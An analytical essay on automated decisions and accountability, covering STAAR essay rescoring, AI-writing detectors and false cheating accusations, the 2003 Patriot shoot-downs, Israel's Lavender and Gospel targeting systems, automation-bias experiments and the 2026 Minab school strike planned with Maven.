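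The districts' strongest reason to contest scores is the risk of losing control of their schools. Texas grades every school and district from A to F, largely on STAAR results. If a school fails five years in a row, the commissioner must close it or replace the district's elected board. Two middle schools in Austin reached that point in August 2026, according to KERA News' *Texas schools see modest improvement in 2026 A-F ratings* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026) reports that eight districts are due to be under state control this school year, six because of failing ratings.

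Small corrections can therefore change a school's or district's rating. Arlington's rescores came too late for the ratings published in August 2025, so the district appealed. That December, 38 of its campuses received higher scores, and some moved from an F to a D, according to The Austin Chronicle. Dallas estimated that rescoring in 2026 improved the ratings of five schools. A separate correction that year, which did not involve the scoring engine, gave extra credit for short typed answers. It helped raise one district's rating from 79 to 80, which moved it from a C to a B (Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026)).

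Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent of a small district in West Texas, complained to the state in 2025 after 37% of the 79 tests she submitted for rescoring received higher scores. An official replied that such discrepancies reflected the "inherent variability in evaluating writing" and were not caused by automated scoring. The agreement figures largely support this. But Rinehart objected that the rating system does not account for that variability, and a district can lose its elected board over a score difference smaller than the difference between two careful readers' scores.

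## Software that flags student work as written by AI

Schools and universities have bought AI detectors since 2023 to find text that students took from chatbots. A student whose essay is flagged can be accused of cheating. More than 40% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 used a detector in the 2024–25 school year, according to a poll cited in NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*.

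### How detectors work

A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so the simplest detectors check how predictable an essay is. They run it through a language model, which calculates how probable each word was given the words before it, and average the results. After "The findings were consistent", for instance, "with" is almost certain and "beneath" is very unlikely. If the model could have predicted most of the essay, the detector labels it as AI-written. This method can wrongly flag people who write plainly or with a small vocabulary, because their writing is predictable too.

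Leading commercial detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects many texts by people and by chatbots, and a neural network learns patterns that distinguish them. One such detector, Pangram, trains on human texts and AI texts that closely match them, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). Such a network can be more accurate, but its predictions are harder to explain. Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company whose detector features in most of the disputes below, warns that it cannot always explain individual predictions in simple terms.

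### What the percentage means

Teachers see a percentage whose meaning depends on the product. Turnitin's model scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and labels it AI if the score is above a threshold. The percentage is the share of sentences labelled AI, excluding lists, tables and references. A result of 40% therefore means that the software attributes two in five of these sentences to AI, not that there is a 40% chance the student cheated. For results from 1% to 19%, Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a number to avoid false alarms.

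Other detectors estimate the probability that a student used AI. In September 2025 a teacher in Maryland sent 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz a screenshot from a detector that put this probability at 30.76% for her assignment about the music she listens to. By that estimate, she had probably written it herself. She messaged the teacher to ask them to try another detector, but got no reply and lost marks. Her mother met the teacher in November and told NPR that the teacher had never seen the message and no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI.

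Even a correct flag does not show that a student broke a rule. The University of Technology Sydney points out in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed.

### Ten thousand essays

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI. If the detector flags 90% of the AI essays and 1% of the student-written ones, it flags 900 AI essays and 90 student-written ones. If the false-alarm rate is 5% instead, it flags 450 student-written essays, and a third of all its flags are wrong.

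| Share of essays written by AI | False-alarm rate | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 50% | 1% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The last column is the positive predictive value, which the university cannot calculate because it does not know how many students use AI. According to Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with the same detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

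As more students use AI, a flag is more likely to be correct, but a student who doesn't use it is no less likely to be falsely flagged. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and errors are independent, a student who submits 20 essays written without AI has an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

### False alarms and edited text

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-language exam. According to Mount Royal University, the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of these essays but almost none by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven detectors flagged were unusually predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reproduces the study, shows that false alarms fell sharply after ChatGPT enriched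 the essays' vocabulary.

Newer detectors do much better on unedited human writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested two of them on essays that applicants to a US master's programme submitted from 2020 to 2022, before they could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero confidently labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays as AI-written, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%. The researchers found no sign that international applicants were falsely flagged more often than others.

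These low rates count only the label "AI". Both products also have a "mixed" label for text written partly by a person and partly by a machine. For 2022, Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays either "AI" or "mixed". Because each applicant wrote several essays, 11.9% of applicants had at least one labelled this way. A school that accuses students over a "mixed" label would therefore accuse far more honest students than the rate for "AI" alone suggests.

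Editing causes more trouble. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had the chatbot Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015 in several ways. They then ran the results through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI text.

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
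| Chatbot improved the wording | 64% | 38% |
| Chatbot wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All chatbot versions after the humaniser | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that a student who openly polishes their own work with AI is more likely to be punished than one who disguises a chatbot's essay. The figures support this, although the instructions given to the chatbot went beyond correcting grammar, and some universities would forbid such rewriting. The detectors were partly right about the polished abstracts, since a machine had chosen many of the words. But their results did not show who had supplied the ideas, which a misconduct panel often needs to know.

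Human editing can also change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional English editing. Some detectors scored the edited versions higher and others lower, and for seven of the 13 detectors the change was large enough to matter in practice.

The good recent results for GPTZero and Pangram do not apply to Turnitin. According to Mount Royal University, Perkins and colleagues reported in 2024 that Turnitin's detector was 50% accurate on unmodified AI text and 7.9% accurate after simple changes such as added spelling mistakes. The company has since added detection of disguised text. It aims for a false-alarm rate below 1% and tests each update on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. To keep false alarms low, it accepts that it will miss some AI writing. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*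 (2026) recounts that Turnitin responded to the 2023 study by reporting that non-native writers had significantly more false alarms only in texts under 300 words. The detector does not process English texts that short. Turnitin's test is far larger than the independent ones, but an average over academic papers can hide a higher false-alarm rate among particular students.

### Accusations at the Australian Catholic University

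The Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them over AI, according to internal documents seen by the broadcaster ABC. Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that the university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, which would be about 1,500 if the ABC's total is right. The dismissal rate is not the detector's error rate, because some referrals had nothing to do with AI and a university may dismiss a case for weak evidence even if the student cheated.

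ACU also said it had immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector, but the ABC's documents indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One report attributed 84% of a paramedic student's essay to AI. When he asked for further evidence, he received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, and students who refused risked having to repeat a unit.

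A nursing student called Madeleine waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" during that time, which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. The university dropped the detector in March 2025, after knowing about its problems for more than a year. It says it no longer asks for search histories, and it expressed regret for the effect of slow investigations on some students.

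### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, went to court over an accusation that he had used AI to write a history essay. He submitted the essay in November 2024, after a tutor from Adelphi's programme for autistic students had helped him with it. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. According to Newsday, the accusation was also based on the essay being "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. Adelphi's academic integrity officer still ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

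Oelze then told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. Instead, he wrote, the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

In January 2026 a state trial judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The judge held in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) that Oelze's email undermined the accusation and that Adelphi had broken its own rules. It had not let Newby consult an adviser, had not considered his detector results, and had sent his appeal to the person who had already ruled against him. The judge did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, so a university with a fair procedure could still use the detector's score as evidence. Newby's own detector results were not much better evidence, because nobody had established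 how often those programs miss AI text.

### How the burden of proof moves to the student

Turnitin tells customers not to use a score as the sole basis for action, and ACU said it followed that rule. The burden of proof still moved to students, partly because a score gives them nothing specific to rebut. A plagiarism report identifies a source, which both sides can compare with the essay. An AI score comes with no source to compare, so students have to show how they wrote the essay, with drafts, notes or a version history. An honest student who wrote it in one sitting may have none of these.

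Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities. If 91% of flags are right, as in the first row of the table of 10,000 essays, a panel could reason that any flagged student is probably guilty. It would then punish all 90 honest students along with the 900 others. Mount Royal University objects that nobody knows the true percentage. This is right, but it becomes less persuasive as more students use AI. A better objection, which Loomis made about his risk score, is that the percentage describes a group, not any one student. Asking students to explain their essays would produce evidence about each of them.

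Washington State University barred cases that relied only on a detector, but from 2023 to 2025 a third of its hearings over AI ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result (Davis, 2026, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*). The hearing boards enforced the policy, but only after the students had had to defend themselves.

### Who answers for a false accusation

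Turnitin says it "does not make a determination of misconduct" and that the final decision rests with the instructor. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told NPR that its product is not a "final smoking gun". This is sound advice, but it also leaves teachers and schools accountable for how they use the scores these companies sell.

Responsibility can shift again within the institution. At Adelphi, the professor expected the integrity office to decide, and the office told Newby that the professor had found him responsible. In Maryland, Ostovitz's school district said that her teacher had used a detector independently and that the district advises staff not to rely on detectors. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and union official, said responsibility ends up with the teacher but should not, because staff have little training or time. That is a fair defence for someone who received a score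 of 100% and no guidance, but a poor one for marking a pupil down over a score of 30.76%.

The institutions that buy detectors could do the most to prevent false accusations. Many universities have essays on file from before ChatGPT and could run them through the detector, as Isley and colleagues did, to measure its false-alarm rate on their own students' writing. Institutions also decide whether to respond to a flag with a conversation or a disciplinary case.

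### Dropping detectors or keeping them

Washington State cancelled its detector in February 2026. Davis calculated that even a 1% false-alarm rate would have meant about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 pieces of work that Turnitin checked in autumn 2024, if students wrote all of that work without AI. If AI wrote half of it, the number would be about 740.

The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's detector in September 2025, and the University of the Free State in South Africa followed in July 2026, according to TimesLIVE's *University of Free State drops AI detectors over accuracy concerns* (2026). Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore will switch its detector off on 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (2026), which quotes the university's email to staff. "Fundamentally unreliable"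 is too strong a description of the best detectors when they check unedited text, but it is reasonable when detectors are used to decide whether a student who edited with AI broke a rule.

Other universities left Turnitin over concerns about how it would use student work. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) explains that the university planned to renew the detector but dropped it because new terms would let the company use student papers to develop AI products. Southampton declined to renew its Turnitin contract over similar concerns, though the company denies the accusations, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026).

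Those who keep detectors mostly use them to decide which work to check more closely. John Grady, a teacher in Ohio, runs every essay through GPTZero. If the result is above 50%, he checks the revision history to see how long the student spent writing, and talks to students who made few edits. He estimates that about 75% of those who used AI admit it, and they then rewrite the essay for less credit. At Washington State, some staff objected to losing the detector mid-semester. They reported substantial unauthorised AI use, especially in online and writing-heavy courses, according to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*.

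Teachers without a detector will still suspect students, and their guesses may be worse than the software's. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. GPTZero had classified as human about a third of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected. Dropping the software could therefore increase false suspicion unless universities also change how they assess students. Several universities that have dropped it recommend oral exams, supervised writing or marked drafts, which take more staff time and are harder to arrange online.

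Dropping a detector also does not help students whom a university has already punished. NTU penalised three students over AI use in 2025. It did not tell CNA whether detectors had contributed to any accusations or whether it would reopen past cases, according to CNA's *SUSS drops AI detector as more Singapore universities question reliability* (2026). One of the three, who has since graduated, said she had heard nothing from the university.

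## Military target recommendations: Gaza, and experiments on operators' trust

A missile crew may have a minute to decide whether to act on a false alert and no way to undo the result, whereas a university can still clear a student who was wrongly flagged. Some of the best-documented cases of such errors come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two allied aircraft.

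### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

A Patriot crew monitors objects that the radar has detected and the computer has classified. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

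The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had not focused on false alarms. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have.

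The battery's crew could do little to check the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The battery lacked the codes for one kind of identification query, and the Tornado's equipment for answering the other kind had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, explains how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and with no ballistic missile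 to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer may be an example of Elish's moral crumple zone, although the board also criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking.

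The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, blamed Patriot's largely automatic operation, poor communications and unreliable identification equipment. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq crews faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 allied flights. They engaged all nine missiles and two allied aircraft, so about 82% of these engagements were against real threats. That is far better than the 12% of Epic's early sepsis alerts that were correct, but a false sepsis alert usually takes up some of a nurse's time, while firing on an allied aircraft can kill its crew.

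Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. A member of the investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. By Thompson's standard for foreseeable mistakes, the Army therefore has a weaker excuse than either crew. It has since taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but has not made their training much longer. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

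### What Gospel and Lavender do

Patriot classifies objects already in the air, while newer systems search intelligence records for things and people to attack. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two of these newer systems in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical targets. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes it as software built on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day.

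Lavender learns the characteristics of known militants and scores everyone else by looking for the same characteristics. According to the Post's sources, a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changed phones and addresses. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

### What the officers said and the army denied

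Most of the well-known figures about Lavender come from an April 2024 report by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The reporters spoke to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces much of the report.

Four of the intelligence officers said Lavender marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then told officers to treat Lavender's output almost as an order and did not require them to examine the evidence behind it. One senior officer, "B.", said he spent 20 seconds on each name, only to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being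 a stamp of approval".

The officers also said that other software tracked the marked men and alerted the army when they entered their homes, often at night with their families. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The IDF rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and officers must weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike. In a longer statement (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026), it added that a second intelligence officer must approve each target and that an operational commander decides whether to strike.

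### What has since been confirmed

The IDF has confirmed that both systems exist. In its longer statement, it says that Habsora suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate and that Lavender organises data about operatives. The dispute is mainly about whether Lavender makes predictions and how carefully people checked its output.

The army's denials about prediction have become narrower. It told the Guardian that it had no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an IDF data-science centre described software that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. Three people familiar with the systems later told the Post that Lavender gives each person a score. In its longer statement, the IDF denies that its tools select targets autonomously but does not repeat the claim that none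 of them makes predictions.

The Post's sources said vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, instead of two. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male.

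*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's article for the claim that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. That conclusion is too strong. The article makes it unlikely that 20 seconds was the rule for every target, but it supports the claim that the check was sometimes as cursory as B. described.

Nobody outside the IDF has confirmed the 37,000 names or the 90% accuracy. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

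### The arithmetic of review

The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. The table shows how much checking the army could have done if the reported figures are right and each soldier worked eight hours a day and did nothing but review Lavender's 37,000 names.

| Time for each name | Total work | Time for 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
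| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | about 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | about 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | about 77 days |

Spending an hour on each name would have delayed the end of the list by about two weeks, or longer because the same staff also vetted buildings and the list kept changing. Delay also has military disadvantages. One of +972's sources argued that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time in a war, and that the army had to accept the errors. But the table suggests that staff could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name, and that the short checks reflected the army's priorities.

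In twenty seconds, an operator can hear whether a voice on a recording is male, but cannot find out whether a man gave his phone to his brother, shares a name with a militant or left Hamas years ago. According to +972's sources, Lavender made mistakes of this kind and also marked police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants.

An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, or about one in 620 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. If one in ten of those wrongly marked was a woman, checking for men would remove 370 names and leave 3,330. Even if half were women, 1,850 men would remain. (These are people marked, not people killed, since the army did not strike everyone on the list.)

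The 10% figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the true number of errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 because of chance alone. B. also said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and a sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of the accuracy of names added at another. Finally, +972 describes the check as measuring links to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government, so someone could have such a link without being a fighter.

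B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is a serious argument for the software. Human analysts also make mistakes, and nobody has published their error rate for comparison. A fair test would have given the same names to analysts working without Lavender and counted both the militants each method missed and the civilians it marked.

### The law for a commander who takes advice

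The law of armed conflict has no special rules for advice from software. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the three general rules that matter most here. Israel has not joined the protocol, but the IDF says it follows all three rules.

Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, fighters and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. If attackers doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The protocol sets no threshold for doubt, so it leaves open whether a 90% chance that someone is a lawful target is enough to permit an attack. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that using them risked violating the rule of distinction.

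Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. The attack is judged on what the commander knew beforehand, not on its result. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for any junior militant would replace that comparison with a quota, so the IDF's denial that it used one matters. Misidentification also undermines the comparison, because killing a man who is not a militant brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his neighbours.

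The rule that bears most directly on advice is the duty to take precautions, under which an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. The Patriot crew could do very little in a minute with a radio relay, but an analyst reviewing a suspect who is asleep at home usually has more time and more records to consult.

The IDF presents the separation between analysts and commanders as a safeguard, but it works only if the commander knows what the analyst relied on. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. A commander cannot calibrate his trust in the software if he does not know which findings came from it.

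### When a mistake is not a crime

A breach of these rules is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. For most crimes the statute requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further in the Galić case (2003), holding that wilfully attacking civilians can include doing so recklessly.

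Suppose Lavender marks a schoolteacher who bought a militant's old phone. The analyst believes the score, the commander believes the analyst, and the strike kills the teacher. Neither meant to attack a civilian. The developer did not order the strike, and the officer who approved Lavender's use had seen it score 90% accuracy on a sample. All four were close to the decision and each may have been careless, but possibly none committed a crime, which is the responsibility gap in its legal form.

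Command responsibility does not necessarily close the accountability gap. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than knowledge, but commanders are liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the analyst made an honest mistake, that is not a crime, so the commander is not liable for it under this rule.

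A known error rate makes it harder for an officer to plead honest mistake. An officer who approves one strike can say that the target was probably a militant. After 50 strikes with a 10% error rate, the chance that every target was correctly identified is about 0.5%, if the errors are independent. The officer then knows that at least one target was almost certainly a civilian, but not which one. A prosecutor could call this recklessness. The defence would reply that intent under the Rome Statute concerns the person attacked in each strike, and that the officer believed each target was a fighter. It is uncertain how a court would rule. The recklessness argument most threatens whoever set the policy, because that person saw the error rate and chose how much checking to require.

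One answer to the gap is that, under international law, a state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and can owe compensation for a violation even if no individual is guilty. This works well when the violation lies in the procedure. If an army could feasibly have checked names for longer and did not, victims can show that it failed to take precautions without identifying the analyst who pressed the button.

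Holding the state responsible helps less when the mistake was reasonable, because the state may then have broken no rule. Enforcement is also weak. Victims usually cannot sue a foreign state, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. South Africa brought its case against Israel under the Genocide Convention, so the case concerns genocide and not every unlawful strike. The Post reports that the case has raised the question of whether software made crucial targeting decisions. An army can also discipline its own people without proving a crime, as the US Army board proposed after the F-18 was lost.

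### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people accept a machine's advice. The participants were 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using a few visible features. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After each answer, most received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. Including a control group that received no advice, there were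 nine conditions.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The researchers also measured how much each person knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. The table shows the estimated chance that someone changed an answer after AI advice, with other characteristics held constant.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
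| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this account, novices distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much and the most knowledgeable use it more sensibly. However, the differences are modest, and only 25 participants reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both knowledge questions correctly.

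People who changed their answers less often were also not necessarily judging better. The advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance when the choice is between friend and enemy. Participants did not know this, but anyone who ignored all the advice would have been no less accurate on average. The better evidence for the theory is that among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately.

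People with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to whether the system had been extensively tested, while those with more trust changed their answers noticeably more often when it had been. An army that publishes its test results may therefore persuade only people who already trust AI.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by looking carefully, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with an AI adviser and the public in 9.0%. After adjustment for differences such as age and AI background, the estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

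Training may explain this, but so may skill, since cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups also took the test three years apart, one before ChatGPT became widespread and one after. More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, whether it was a human or an AI. Testing made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

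The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as a sign of aversion to algorithms. That figure is doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials in total, and the study counts 516, so the count seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change.

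Rejecting a machine's correct output can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

Both experiments gave people a picture they could check for themselves, which an analyst who sees a Lavender score without the intelligence behind it doesn't have, however well trained. No one in the experiments had a superior demanding more targets, as B. said he had. Kahn and colleagues note that if an army's senior officers write procedures that instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers, not with the bias of the person at the screen.

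## The Maven system and the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American planners had prepared the day's strikes using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and proposes targets. Both the planners and the software relied on a military record that had been wrong for years, whereas the mistakes that officers attributed to Lavender in Gaza came from its predictions about people.

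### What Maven does

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme that first used AI to find people and vehicles in military images and video. The data company Palantir builds the broader Maven Smart System. According to Air Force Times, this system brings satellite images, drone feeds, radar and intercepted signals into one interface, classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans. The contract for the system is worth $1.3 billion.

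Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that planners click and drag items within a single program, cutting hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets and help rank the ways of hitting them, including details such as the fuel and munitions required. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets in Iran and choose the weapons.

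Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Albergotti reports that Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven's users. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that Claude had apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets, although some early coverage had suggested that a chatbot picked the school. A summary can still affect a decision, for example by leaving out a doubt expressed in the original document, but nobody has published evidence that this happened at Minab.

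### A school in a military database

The most detailed account of the error comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that supplies targets, which continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

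The school was easy to find by other means. It had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Albergotti notes that it also appeared in Iranian business listings.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials had relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This seems inconsistent with the 2018 image, because a picture taken in 2019 should have shown the same pitch and painted walls. The officials' imagery may have been older than reported, or they may have looked at a usable picture and seen only the base they expected. Newer images would prevent the first mistake but not necessarily the second.

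### From the database to the strike

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check how they fitted an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. The school was entered in Maven under its old classification, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

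It then had to pass through what the military calls the kill chain, the sequence of steps from intelligence to the launch of a weapon. This traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets to weapons), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the site's military status stayed high throughout.

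The number of reviewers matters less than whether they check different things. Suppose each of six reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing that a target is a school. If they check independently, all six will miss it in only one of 64 cases. If all six consult the same database entry, they are more like one reviewer and will miss it at least half the time. A lawyer who relies on an entry that wrongly lists the school as a naval headquarters can give sound advice about attacking a naval headquarters without noticing that the building is a school.

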